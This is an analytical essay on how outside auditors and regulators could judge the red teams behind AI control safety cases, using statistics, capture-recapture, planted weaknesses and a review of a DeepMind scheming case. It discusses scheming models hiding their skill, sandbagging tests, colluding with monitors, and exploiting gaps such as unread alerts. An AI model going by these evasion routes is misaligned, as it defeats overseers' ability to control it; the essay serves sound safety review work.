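# How outside auditors and regulators could judge the red team behind an AI control safety case

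## What a control safety case claims and why its red team needs checking

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have long written them, and researchers and AI developers have more recently tried to adapt them to frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. A control safety case covers a model that may be misaligned, meaning it may pursue goals its developer did not intend. The developer argues that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. The main evidence comes from a red team, a group of people who use their own tools and AI models to attack the safeguards in the model's place. If the attacks fail, the developer presents that as evidence of safety. The strength of this evidence depends on the team, and an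 external reviewer (a government institute, a regulator, or a private or nonprofit assessor) has to judge the team without having been present for its tests.

### The argument from control

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope states which system the case covers, in which setting and with which safeguards running. The objectives state how much risk is tolerable, for example a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments have to connect test results and other evidence to that limit. Typically the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

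A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue otherwise. It is not enough for the developer to report good practice, such as testing with state-of-the-art methods. It must establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. Safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to think through the dangers of their own systems, and safety cases developed as the alternative. Critics of safety cases reply that an adequate case is very hard to write and review, so a poor one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the method, although most practitioners believe it works. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes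 safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and calling an argument defensible is meaningful only if someone will challenge it.

The kind of safety argument a developer can make depends on the model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds in *Safety Cases* (2024). Suppose the worry is that a model might sabotage its developer's computer systems. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill to do this in any realistic setting, even without safeguards (inability). It could argue that the model may well have the skill, but that the measures around the model would stop it (control). It could argue that the model has both the skill and the opportunity but reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness). With much more powerful systems, the developer could defer to AI advisers whose judgement it has good reason to trust (deference).

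Control is attractive because nobody has to settle what the model wants. Clymer and colleagues instead make the pessimistic assumption that some of the models and users involved will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A red team then tries to list those strategies and show that none of them gets past the safeguards, but it is unlikely to think of everything. The inability argument, whose structure the control argument follows, therefore requires the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the users and AI systems it stands in for at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues admit that this could be difficult to justify.

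### How the test works

The argument relies on a control evaluation, in which a red team stands in for a misaligned model and tries to defeat the safeguards. Soto (2025) described the steps in *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk he gave as a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A blue team chooses and documents the safeguards. The red team then instructs or further trains an AI model to work against them deliberately. The evaluators run this hostile model in a simulation of the setting where the real model will work, or in the production system itself, and record whether it causes the harm. Published research can guide the choice of safeguards, but Soto argues that developers still have to test their own because every real setting differs from the published ones in many small ways.

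The developer uses the results to estimate risk in deployment. In the simplest version, it multiplies the share of attacks that succeeded by the number of chances the real model would have to attack, then compares the product with the limit in its objectives. The estimate holds in deployment only if the hostile model was about as good at attacking as the real one would be and the safeguards keep running as tested. Soto gives the example of employees who, out of laziness or malice, stop doing their part of the procedure.

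Someone also has to set the limits of the exercise, and people can reasonably disagree about them. A red team can be too strong. If it trains its hostile version of the model to have an ability that careful testing has shown the deployed model lacks, the developer ends up defending against an attack the deployed model could not carry out. Someone must also decide which of a system's AI models the red team may replace with hostile ones, and how closely the imitation must match the real setting. Soto proposes giving these decisions to an impartial "green team" inside the developer, which would arbitrate the evaluation and consult outside experts.

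### Two readings of a failed attack

A hypothetical company wants a model to maintain its internal software but fears that the model might sabotage it. Its red team makes 200 sabotage attempts, and none succeeds. The company reports in its safety case that the safeguards held in all 200 trials.

That sentence would be true of two very different exercises. In one, six specialists with full documentation worked for three months, using a model they had trained for the purpose. In the other, two engineers on loan from another project had a week and guessed at how the safeguards worked. Say a reviewer starts at even odds that the safeguards have a serious hole, and that the specialists would find such a hole nine times in ten while the engineers would find it one time in ten. If there is no hole, both teams fail. The probability that a hole exists, given that the team failed, is then

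- for the specialists, (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9%;
- for the engineers, (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 47%.

The engineers' clean record has barely changed the reviewer's estimate from 50%. A reviewer who cannot tell which team did the work, and thinks the two equally likely, ends with an estimate of 33%. More trials by the engineers would not help much either. If the trials are independent, no successes in 200 gives 95% confidence that the attacks they tried succeed less than about 1.5% of the time, but it puts no limit on the success rate of attacks they never thought of.

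The two exercises differ in red-team adequacy, which is whether the red team had enough skill, information, resources and freedom for its failure to count as evidence of safety.

The company would like readers to assume that specialists did the red teaming. A successful attack means a redesign, another round of testing and a later launch, and Soto thinks elapsed time and research hours are the resources developers can least spare. Without cheating, a manager who cuts the exercise from eight weeks to two saves money and, on average, gets a cleaner result. The company also has a reason to want a thorough test, because if it deceives itself about its safeguards it may later suffer the sabotage they were meant to prevent, but the harm from delay is certain and comes first. Clymer and colleagues recommend that institutions review safety cases alongside "risk cases", which argue that the AI system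 is dangerous.

### What a reviewer needs to ask

The score alone will not tell a reviewer which team produced it. The questions to put to the developer are roughly these:

- How good are these people at this kind of work? Past successes against comparable safeguards say more than job titles, especially where others had believed the safeguards sound.
- What did the team know about the system? A model that works inside a company for months may learn a good deal about the safeguards around it. A team that had to guess what the model would know starts at a disadvantage.
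- How much time and computing power did it have, and did it stop because it had run out of ideas or because the deadline had arrived?
- Which AI models did it use, and how much work went into elicitation, that is, into getting those models to show the most they can do? A strong model with poor instructions can look like a weak one.
- Could the team choose its own methods? If the developer ruled some out, the reviewer needs the list and the reason for each.
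- Who decided what counted as a success, and did they decide before or after they saw the results?

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. If a highly skilled red team may try only three methods, it has tested the safeguards against only those three. Some restrictions are proper, such as barring the red team from using an ability that the deployed model demonstrably lacks, so a reviewer cannot mark the developer down for every restriction. The reviewer needs to check the reason for each restriction and the evidence supporting that reason.

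### Generating facts and analysing evidence

In his notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, separates fact generation from evidence analysis. Fact generation adds new facts to the record, such as the result of a fresh attack on the safeguards. It includes independent testing, in which an external reviewer designs and runs the tests. Evidence analysis means working out what existing facts imply about risk. It includes document review, in which the reviewer judges a safety case from its text and supporting records.

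Shlegeris sorts actual projects this way. He counts the dangerous-capability tests by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and by the UK institute as fact generation, and METR's review of a sabotage risk report by the AI company Anthropic as evidence analysis. He counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as both. He finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing treat the two activities as one, since they seem to call for different skills, and he sees no great benefit in having one organisation do both. For example, the people who probe a company's computer security need not work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment. He also suspects that, in the period of greatest risk, outsiders should generate only a fairly small part of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest.

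The division is harder to maintain for red teams. A developer's figure for the size of its training run, if correctly measured, means much the same whoever measured it, but the meaning of "no attack succeeded" depends on which team did the attacking. An analyst who runs no tests must therefore still judge the quality of the testing. If Shlegeris is right that few facts should come from outside, much of that judgment will rest on the developer's account of its own team.

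The developer's account may leave out details such as how long the team had. Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, and by that standard the omission counts against the developer. Shlegeris sees a dilemma: a reviewer who fills gaps with a best guess gives any company with embarrassing answers a reason to keep quiet, but one who marks silence harshly is no longer giving an honest estimate of the risk, and the company can dismiss the verdict as uninformed. He recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, at first gave Google a poor mark on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. A reviewer could partly resolve the dilemma by publishing a best estimate alongside a list of the questions the developer did not answer.

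### Why the question became practical in 2026

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability and to turn to control as their models grew more capable. OpenAI's public statements during 2026 fit that expectation. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked new urgency about its safeguards to the July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model might cross the company's highest threshold for cyber capability.

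In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" (reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does). The proposed requirement is only for documentation, which would "ideally" amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training but not the use of a finished model, whether inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

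The guidelines include dissents, audits and approval by senior leaders, among them the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought adopting all of them would put the field far ahead of where it was, but doubted that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He may be right, since Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must go beyond a list of good practices.

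By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. For training, the company relies heavily on security and containment because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. This is a control argument, though OpenAI does not call it one. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Four outside organisations, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also have a role.

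At least some of the red team for this containment is made up of AI models. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out, to learn whether the barriers hold against models this capable. This partly answers the question about the quality of the models used. It also makes the question about skill harder to answer, because a model that OpenAI cannot yet fully trust may not try its hardest to escape when OpenAI asks it to.

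## What a red team's failure can and cannot prove

In the earlier example of the software-maintenance model, the reviewer's conclusion depended on how likely each team was to find a serious hole. The example assumed those chances, but a real reviewer has to estimate them and cannot do that well from a clean record alone.

### The red team has to outdo the model

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on control against a scheming model, meaning a misaligned one that pursues its goals covertly and strategically. One condition is that the red team must be better than the model at subverting the safeguards. If the model is the better attacker, the team's failure is only weak evidence that the model would fail too. Balesni and colleagues "are not aware of any strategy to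 reliably demonstrate" that a red team is better, and they are unsure whether any team could be better than a sufficiently capable system.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which adapts the control argument to models that might manipulate people, sets a slightly weaker standard. It requires the red team's stand-in to attack at least as competently as the real model. A reviewer would struggle to apply either standard because both compare the team's skill at attacking with the model's. Nobody can reliably measure the model's skill, since a scheming model has every reason to hide it.

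Balesni and colleagues invent a safety case to show where the condition applies. An AI agent inside a company prepares training data for other models and might tamper with it. With no safeguards, a hostile version of the agent succeeds in about half of its simulated attempts. The red team then defeats two successive sets of safeguards. Against the third set, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of those it flags, so about 1.5% go undetected. Half of these fail anyway because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75%. A judge, who arbitrates between the red team and the defenders, accepts that risk.

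All of these rates describe only the attacks this team made. To apply the 0.75% to real use, the safety case must also claim that the attacks were as capable as a real misaligned agent's and that the team missed no significantly better strategy. The team also may not train its attacks against one of the new monitors, which reads the model's internal activity, because Balesni and colleagues think this would make the test impossible for the defenders to win. They rely instead on separate tests of whether the monitor works in varied conditions and whether the model could learn to evade it. An external reviewer would have to ask for those tests, since the 0.75% does not cover an attacker who had trained against the monitor.

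### Four advantages and how to check them

Balesni and colleagues know of no way to demonstrate a red team's superiority, but they give four reasons why one might be superior for now. A reviewer can check each reason, at least in part.

A red team can fail, learn from the failure and try again, whereas a deployed model that fails will probably get caught. The team's records should show whether it did learn and retry, including when it made each attempt, what it changed afterwards, and whether its results were still improving when it stopped. Whether the model would get caught depends on what happens after a suspicious action in real use. Some safeguards quietly substitute the output of a weaker, trusted model and carry on, and Balesni and colleagues point out that a model could then make many failed attempts before anyone noticed. A model could also keep trying if alerts went unread for a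 week, so the reviewer should ask who receives an alert, how soon that person reads it, and whether the model keeps working in the meantime.

The team may also know things that the model does not, such as the company's security protocols. To check this, the reviewer can ask for a dated list of the documents the team received, then interview its members about the safeguards. The model must not have access to the same documents. In the invented safety case, the agent can read the company's code repositories and internal messages, where employees might well discuss the safeguards. Someone would have to search everything the agent can read before claiming this advantage.

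Extra permissions are the easiest of the four to verify. If the team could use a search engine and the model cannot, an auditor can confirm this by comparing the two access lists and making a few spot checks. The advantage is also easy to lose, because the developer could give the model internet access three months later and the red team's report would stay the same.

The last advantage is help from AI models that the developer trusts because they seem too weak to scheme. A reviewer can examine the grounds for that trust. In the invented case, the helper fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires. The value of the help is harder to establish. One way would be to have comparable groups attack the same safeguards with and without the helper. Balesni and colleagues claim only that such help reduces the gap between people and a superhuman system, and a helper chosen for its weakness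 is unlikely to close it.

These checks can establish that the advantages exist, but not that they outweigh whatever skill the model has beyond the team's. A club chess player who is allowed to take back moves can beat a somewhat stronger opponent but will probably still lose to a grandmaster. Clymer and colleagues, who list much the same advantages, think these could justify confidence in a red team while AI systems are moderately capable. They doubt this for systems whose work people can no longer reliably evaluate, since such a system might also devise evasion plans that no red team had considered. They counter that a model with work to do cannot use all its computing power to plan an escape, so it might produce superhuman work and still plan worse than a dedicated team. They are unsure how far this holds, and it is a weak basis for a regulator's approval.

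The red team must also want to find flaws. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a separate condition, because red-teamers who want the product to ship may hold back a little. They suggest basing part of the team's pay on the flaws it finds (with more for bigger flaws), keeping members' pay independent of the company's success, and including outsiders. A reviewer can read contracts and ask about share options, but Balesni and colleagues call it "an open problem" whether such arrangements produce enough effort.

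### A margin of safety

Since red teams will inevitably miss some strategies, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show that an AI system falls far short of a dangerous ability. They suggest measuring this margin of safety with easier versions of the dangerous task, or with its component parts. If a system can complete only the easier versions, the margin is the difference in difficulty between those and the real task. The margin must be large enough to cover, among other things, improvements in scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to extend what it can do. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a task, and somebody else may find it after the system is in use.

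Clymer and colleagues say that developers could show a wide margin for control as well. A natural way would be to make the test harder for the safeguards until they fail. Suppose that a red team fails against three safeguards together, fails again with any one of them switched off, and succeeds only with two switched off. Its failure against the full set is then stronger evidence than it would be alone. The developer could also give the attackers information or permissions that the model will never have. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* allows for a margin large enough to keep the total risk acceptable even if conditions in use drift from those in the test.

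Effort is a better unit for the margin than a ratio of success rates. A developer whose limit is 1% and whose red team succeeded in 0.1% of attempts could claim a tenfold margin. That would protect it against errors in measuring the attacks it tested, but a more capable attacker might use a different attack. Certifiers of security products already score the effort that an attack requires, but no one has settled how large the margin should be for AI control.

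### No success in 300 attempts

The engineers' 200 failures came with an upper bound of about 1.5%. Another invented example gives the arithmetic behind such a bound. A red team makes 300 independent attempts to defeat a set of safeguards, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

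p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true success rate were any higher, the chance of seeing so few successes would be less than one in twenty.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and red-team attempts often will not be. If the 300 attempts were variations on five ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made five attempts, and the formula gives a bound of about 45%. A reviewer should ask how many distinct approaches the team tried and be suspicious of a large total reported without that number.

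As with the engineers' trials, the 1% applies only to the kinds of attack the team made. If those kinds cover 95% of what the model might try, and the remaining 5% would always succeed, the bound becomes 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. Almost all of that comes from the untested 5%, so more of the same testing barely helps. Ten times as many attempts, all failures, would lower the bound only to about 5.1%.

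The 6% figure favours the developer because it is calculated as if the model picked attacks at random and chose an untested kind one time in twenty. A model pursuing its best available strategy, as the control argument assumes, would take an unguarded route every time it recognised one. The 300 failures set no useful limit on how often such a model would succeed.

No one can measure the 95% either. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, describes the main aim of current practice as coverage, a comprehensive view of the ways a system could do harm. Red-teamers pursue it with detailed taxonomies of risks, though the proposal acknowledges that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". A taxonomy can contain only the attacks that people have thought of, and some of those remain untestable. *AI Integrity* (2026), which argues for government-led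 red-team exercises at frontier companies, describes as uncertain how to red-team the poisoning of a model's initial training data. A reviewer cannot assign a percentage to such a gap but can require the developer to list it among the attacks not tested.

### Estimating the weaknesses nobody found

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many frogs live in a pond. In a method called capture-recapture, they catch some frogs, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked frogs turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of the pond's frogs. If the two batches contain n₁ and n₂ frogs, with m in both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the whole population is n₁ × n₂ / m.

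Suppose two red teams separately test the same system's safeguards. One finds 12 weaknesses and the other 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

Programmers adopted the idea in the 1970s. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, a 1997 technical report by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, traces the two-tester version to a 1973 report by S. L. Basin, who treated the first tester's finds as the marked animals. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its first use in software inspection, where several people read the same document for faults, to 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues applied it to software designs. They had no design with a known number of faults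 to test the method on, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

The formula works only if the two searches are independent and every weakness is equally easy to find. Teams that think alike break the first condition. They look in the same places, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. If the two teams in the example had shared 9 finds instead of 6, they would have found 13 weaknesses between them and the estimated total would be 13.3, so a reader might conclude that almost nothing was left. In the worst case, neither team would ever look for a whole class of weakness, and that class would have no effect on the estimate. If the teams instead divided the work between them, they would share few finds and the estimate would be too high.

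Shared gaps of this kind are likely in AI. *AI Integrity* reports that conventional cyber teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, while machine-learning security specialists may lack the tradecraft of state hackers. Two teams with the same background would share these gaps and so agree too often. A reviewer would do better to ask for two teams with different training, each free to attack the whole system and kept from communicating with the other until both have finished.

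Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections. Software professionals at NASA had read requirements documents whose faults the researchers already knew, including 29 in a 17-page specification for a cash machine. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best version, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others, had a median error between 5% and 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates are too low when the method's assumptions aren't met, and proposed a correction based on experience. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, judged the existing estimates "far too unreliable".

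An estimate from two red teams therefore deserves little confidence. Hiring four would be expensive, but a developer could approximate it by having one team's members work alone for the first few weeks before comparing notes. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column on security measurement, proposed something similar for ordinary software, with three or more independent penetration tests (hired attackers trying to break in) on the same target. Geer knew of nobody who had applied the technique to undiscovered security flaws. Ahrefors and colleagues had earlier complained that researchers kept evaluating the statistical models while practical experience with them was lacking.

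The method also fails when neither team finds a weakness, which is when a control safety case most needs help, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A reviewer would have to use earlier rounds in which the teams did find weaknesses, and make sure that both attacked the same version of the system. But repairs made after those rounds change the system. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that an estimate for one version of a program may be worth little if its developers are changing the code quickly and adding new flaws.

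*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and argues that modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. If so, "about 4 remain" can only mean 4 of the kind these teams were finding. A low estimate is therefore no ground for approval, but a high estimate from two similar teams still shows that something is wrong with the safeguards, because the usual error would have made the number too low.

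### Planting weaknesses to test the team

A more direct approach is for someone outside the red team to hide weaknesses in a test copy of the safeguards, which the team then attacks without knowing what is there. The share of hidden weaknesses it finds is an estimate of its detection rate, which the reviewer of the software-maintenance model had to assume.

Suppose, in a third invented example, that a team finds 8 of 10 planted weaknesses. Its measured detection rate is 80%, but ten is a small sample, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 44% to about 97%. A team with a true rate below that range would rarely find as many as 8, and one with a true rate above it would rarely find as few. In the earlier calculation, which started from even odds, a detection rate of 80% leaves a 17% chance that there is a hole after a clean record. That chance is 36% at the low end of the interval and 3%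 at the high end. Ten planted weaknesses are therefore enough to expose a hopeless team but not to distinguish a mediocre one from an excellent one. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%, but this requires inventing 100 plausible weaknesses.

This method also comes from software. Briand and colleagues credit it to a 1972 IBM report by H. Mills, *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*, which proposed adding artificial errors to a program before testing. A guide to software testing from the US National Bureau of Standards gives his formula. If testers find K of S planted errors and I genuine ones, the estimated number of genuine errors is I × S / K. A team that found 8 of 10 planted weaknesses and 4 real ones would estimate that there are 5 real ones in total, including one it has not found.

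Mills also calculated that if testers find all S planted errors and no genuine ones, the confidence that the program has no genuine errors is S / (S + 1), which is 91% for 10 planted errors and 99% for 99. These figures, which would be very attractive in a safety case, hold only if genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The software engineer John Musa and his colleagues objected that planted errors are much easier to find, because it is difficult to make artificial errors that resemble natural ones.

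The objection is stronger for AI safeguards. People can plant only the weaknesses they can imagine, but a model might find one they did not imagine. The share of planted weaknesses that the team finds is therefore probably higher than the share of real ones it would find. Reintroducing real weaknesses that the developer has repaired since earlier versions would make the test more realistic, provided that nobody on the team has seen them. The person who plants the weaknesses should have a different background from the team's and should keep the number secret, so that the team does not stop once it has found them all. An external reviewer without access to the safeguards could have a separate group inside the company plant the weaknesses and deposit a sealed list of them before the test. As with capture-recapture, a poor result is more reliable than a good one. If a team misses half of a set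 of fairly easy weaknesses, its failure to find real ones is little evidence that the safeguards are sound.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* reports proposals to plant vulnerabilities to measure security testers. The nearest counterpart in AI is work by Marks and colleagues, described in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), in which red teams embed a hidden objective in a language model and blue teams try to detect it. That exercise tests the people who investigate a model, whereas a control safety case needs a test of the people who attack the safeguards. A brief search found no control evaluation that had used either planted weaknesses or capture-recapture to test its red team. Planting looks like the better method to try, because it works with a single team and still gives a result when that team finds no real weakness.

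### Why the verdict expires

A judgement that a red team was adequate applies to one team against one model, with particular permissions and safeguards. The hypothetical safety case by Balesni and colleagues covers one year of use and includes the claim that the agent's capabilities will not increase significantly in that time. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers state a fixed deployment period and that regulators reassess the case before extending it, as they do when renewing certificates in other industries.

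A human red team that was slightly better than the model at evading safeguards in January may well be worse by the summer, because people improve far more slowly than models do. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues judged that the best publicly known agents could do tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes, and they expected developers to have agents capable of six to eight hours' work by early 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, uses a measure devised by METR, the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time. It estimates that this length doubles every 4.2 months, which is about a sevenfold increase in a year. The measure does not cover skill at evading safeguards, so a reviewer cannot use it to calculate when a red team's result will be out of date.

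The safeguards can weaken even if the model stays the same. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers grow less vigilant over long uneventful periods, that researchers may publish new attacks, and that a model may learn about the safeguards around it. They recommend regular simulated attacks, and would also let the red team keep proposing attacks after deployment and let the judge pause the system if a proposal is serious enough. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to revoke the certificate if it does not.

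An expiry date is too crude to be the only limit on a verdict. Within a week of approval, the developer might introduce a stronger model, connect the existing one to the internet or replace a monitor. Any of these changes could remove an advantage the verdict relied on, so the reviewer should list those advantages and treat the loss of any as grounds for a new review. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop for changes that nobody reports.

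### Whether AI-assisted red teams can keep up

If people improve more slowly than models, the obvious remedy is to give the red team better models. Clymer and colleagues count AI assistance among the team's crucial advantages. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, says that the number and variety of products made fully manual testing impractical, and that the team's automation tool, PyRIT, helped it find important vulnerabilities faster and cover more of the risks. This is the team's own assessment of its tool, but the gain in volume is easy to believe. People still have a role. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates, describes manual red teaming as critical for discovering new kinds of attack.

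The first objection is the doubt already raised about OpenAI's AI attackers, that a model nobody fully trusts may hold back. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a misaligned model used as a monitor might collude with the model it monitors. A misaligned model used as an attacker could similarly go easy on safeguards that it, or a copy of it, will later face.

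Developers can try to remove the reluctance through training. The main proposal Balesni and colleagues describe is to train the model on examples of the best possible performance at similar tasks, which should make it hard for the model to feign inability. The examples have to come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it tried. The technique is therefore least dependable for attacks beyond human skill, where people most need the model's help, because no such examples exist.

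Honest AI attackers have weaknesses too. One model may generate thousands of attempts from a few ideas, which makes the zero-success bound look much tighter than it is. Two teams that rely on the same model will tend to think alike, which lowers a capture-recapture estimate. Poor elicitation is another risk, and METR has found it in a developer's report. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that developers increasingly use AI models to decide whether an attack succeeded. A lenient judge will count successes as failures, so the reviewer should have people rescore a sample of the attempts.

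AI models can still be useful in red teams, because any weakness they exploit is real whatever their motives, and the developer can repair it. The doubts apply to their failures. Planted weaknesses offer a partial check, since an attacker that misses many of them is either unable to find them or unwilling to report them, although a scheming model might recognise the planted ones and report only those. Reviewers can also compare generations of models. Balesni and colleagues advise further investigation when a larger model does no better, or does worse, than its predecessor on tests of dangerous capabilities. By the same reasoning, if a new AI attacker finds fewer weaknesses than the old one did in an unchanged copy of the safeguards, the reviewer should investigate the attacker before treating the result as evidence that the safeguards work.

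## What reviewers have found by reading safety cases

Planting weaknesses or bringing in a second red team requires the developer's cooperation. A reviewer will often have only a document to begin with, and two groups have published detailed accounts of judging a developer's safety argument from that starting point. One worked almost entirely from the published text. The other, METR, saw unpublished material and could question the developer's staff. Both had to decide how much a model's failure in a test proves, although neither was reviewing a control safety case built on a red team.

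### Working from the published text

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for the use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked on it about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers saw none of the company's internal records.

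In this inability case, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the skill to cause severe harm by scheming. The company tested the model directly rather than having a red team stand in for it, so the findings apply to control only by analogy. A reviewer could still use the same method on a control case.

Bloomfield had developed the method, Assurance 2.0, with the computer scientist John Rushby. The reviewer first breaks the safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a set of test results. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, establishes the claim above it. By the end, no credible doubt should remain that could change the conclusion.

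Google DeepMind's main claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. It argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and the setting it works in) to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The evidence came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The main claim follows if both supporting claims are true, so the reviewers put most of their effort into checking them.

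They also checked whether an argument connected each piece of evidence to its claim, and often found none. Google DeepMind used its test results to support claims about real-world scheming without separately arguing that the tests measured the skill real scheming requires. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in an earlier template for arguing that a model poses no new cyber risk, so the problem may be common in the field.

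### Defeaters and counter-cases

A defeater is a specific doubt that undermines a step in a safety case if left unanswered. Two of the reviewers each took a branch of the argument, wrote down their doubts about each step, and then criticised each other's lists. They published 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already acknowledged in its own paper.

Some defeaters are reasons to think that a claim is false. Google DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so it thought a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over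 $460 million. Neither accident required anyone to hide anything. They show that a single change that gets past ordinary controls can cause severe harm, so a scheming model might need only one such change. They do not show that someone could do such damage on purpose and go unnoticed.

Other defeaters remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, a highly skilled model might get a low score on a test by deliberately doing badly. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, but Barrett and colleagues objected that admitting a doubt does not answer it. The developer can answer it with evidence or narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies. Otherwise, somebody has to estimate the remaining risk and openly accept it. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for the near future, but it had not estimated the risk from its unresolved defeaters or explained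 why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers asked whether each set of results was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They graded the answers on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and gave no numbers because they thought these would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that, on these tasks, the model did not reliably show stealth at a top human level or the kind of situational awareness the tests measured. They found only weak support for the claims that the model lacked these abilities in real use, which were the ones that mattered for deployment.

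The reviewers had several reasons for the lower grade. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The tests also examined the model largely on its own. The reviewers drew a diagram of the system that employees would probably use, with its memory, tools, monitors and human overseers, and found that the tests covered one of its eleven components.

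The team then wrote three counter-cases, which are full arguments, with their own claims and evidence, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. In the first, the team argued that Google DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the abilities in question; in the second, that the company had relied on human oversight without describing it; and in the third, that testing a product is insufficient without evidence about the organisation that builds it. Counter-cases resemble the risk cases that Clymer and colleagues recommended. Feakins and colleagues object to risk cases because authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them, and because their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. A counter-case is less ambitious than a risk case and easier to write, since its author does not have to show that harm will happen.

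Google DeepMind could dispute some of the findings. The reviewers marked down the form of its argument (the model needs both abilities and lacks at least one) partly because their guidance discourages that form, although the logic is valid. They also judged the paper by the standards of a real deployment decision, but could not establish whether anyone had used it to make one.

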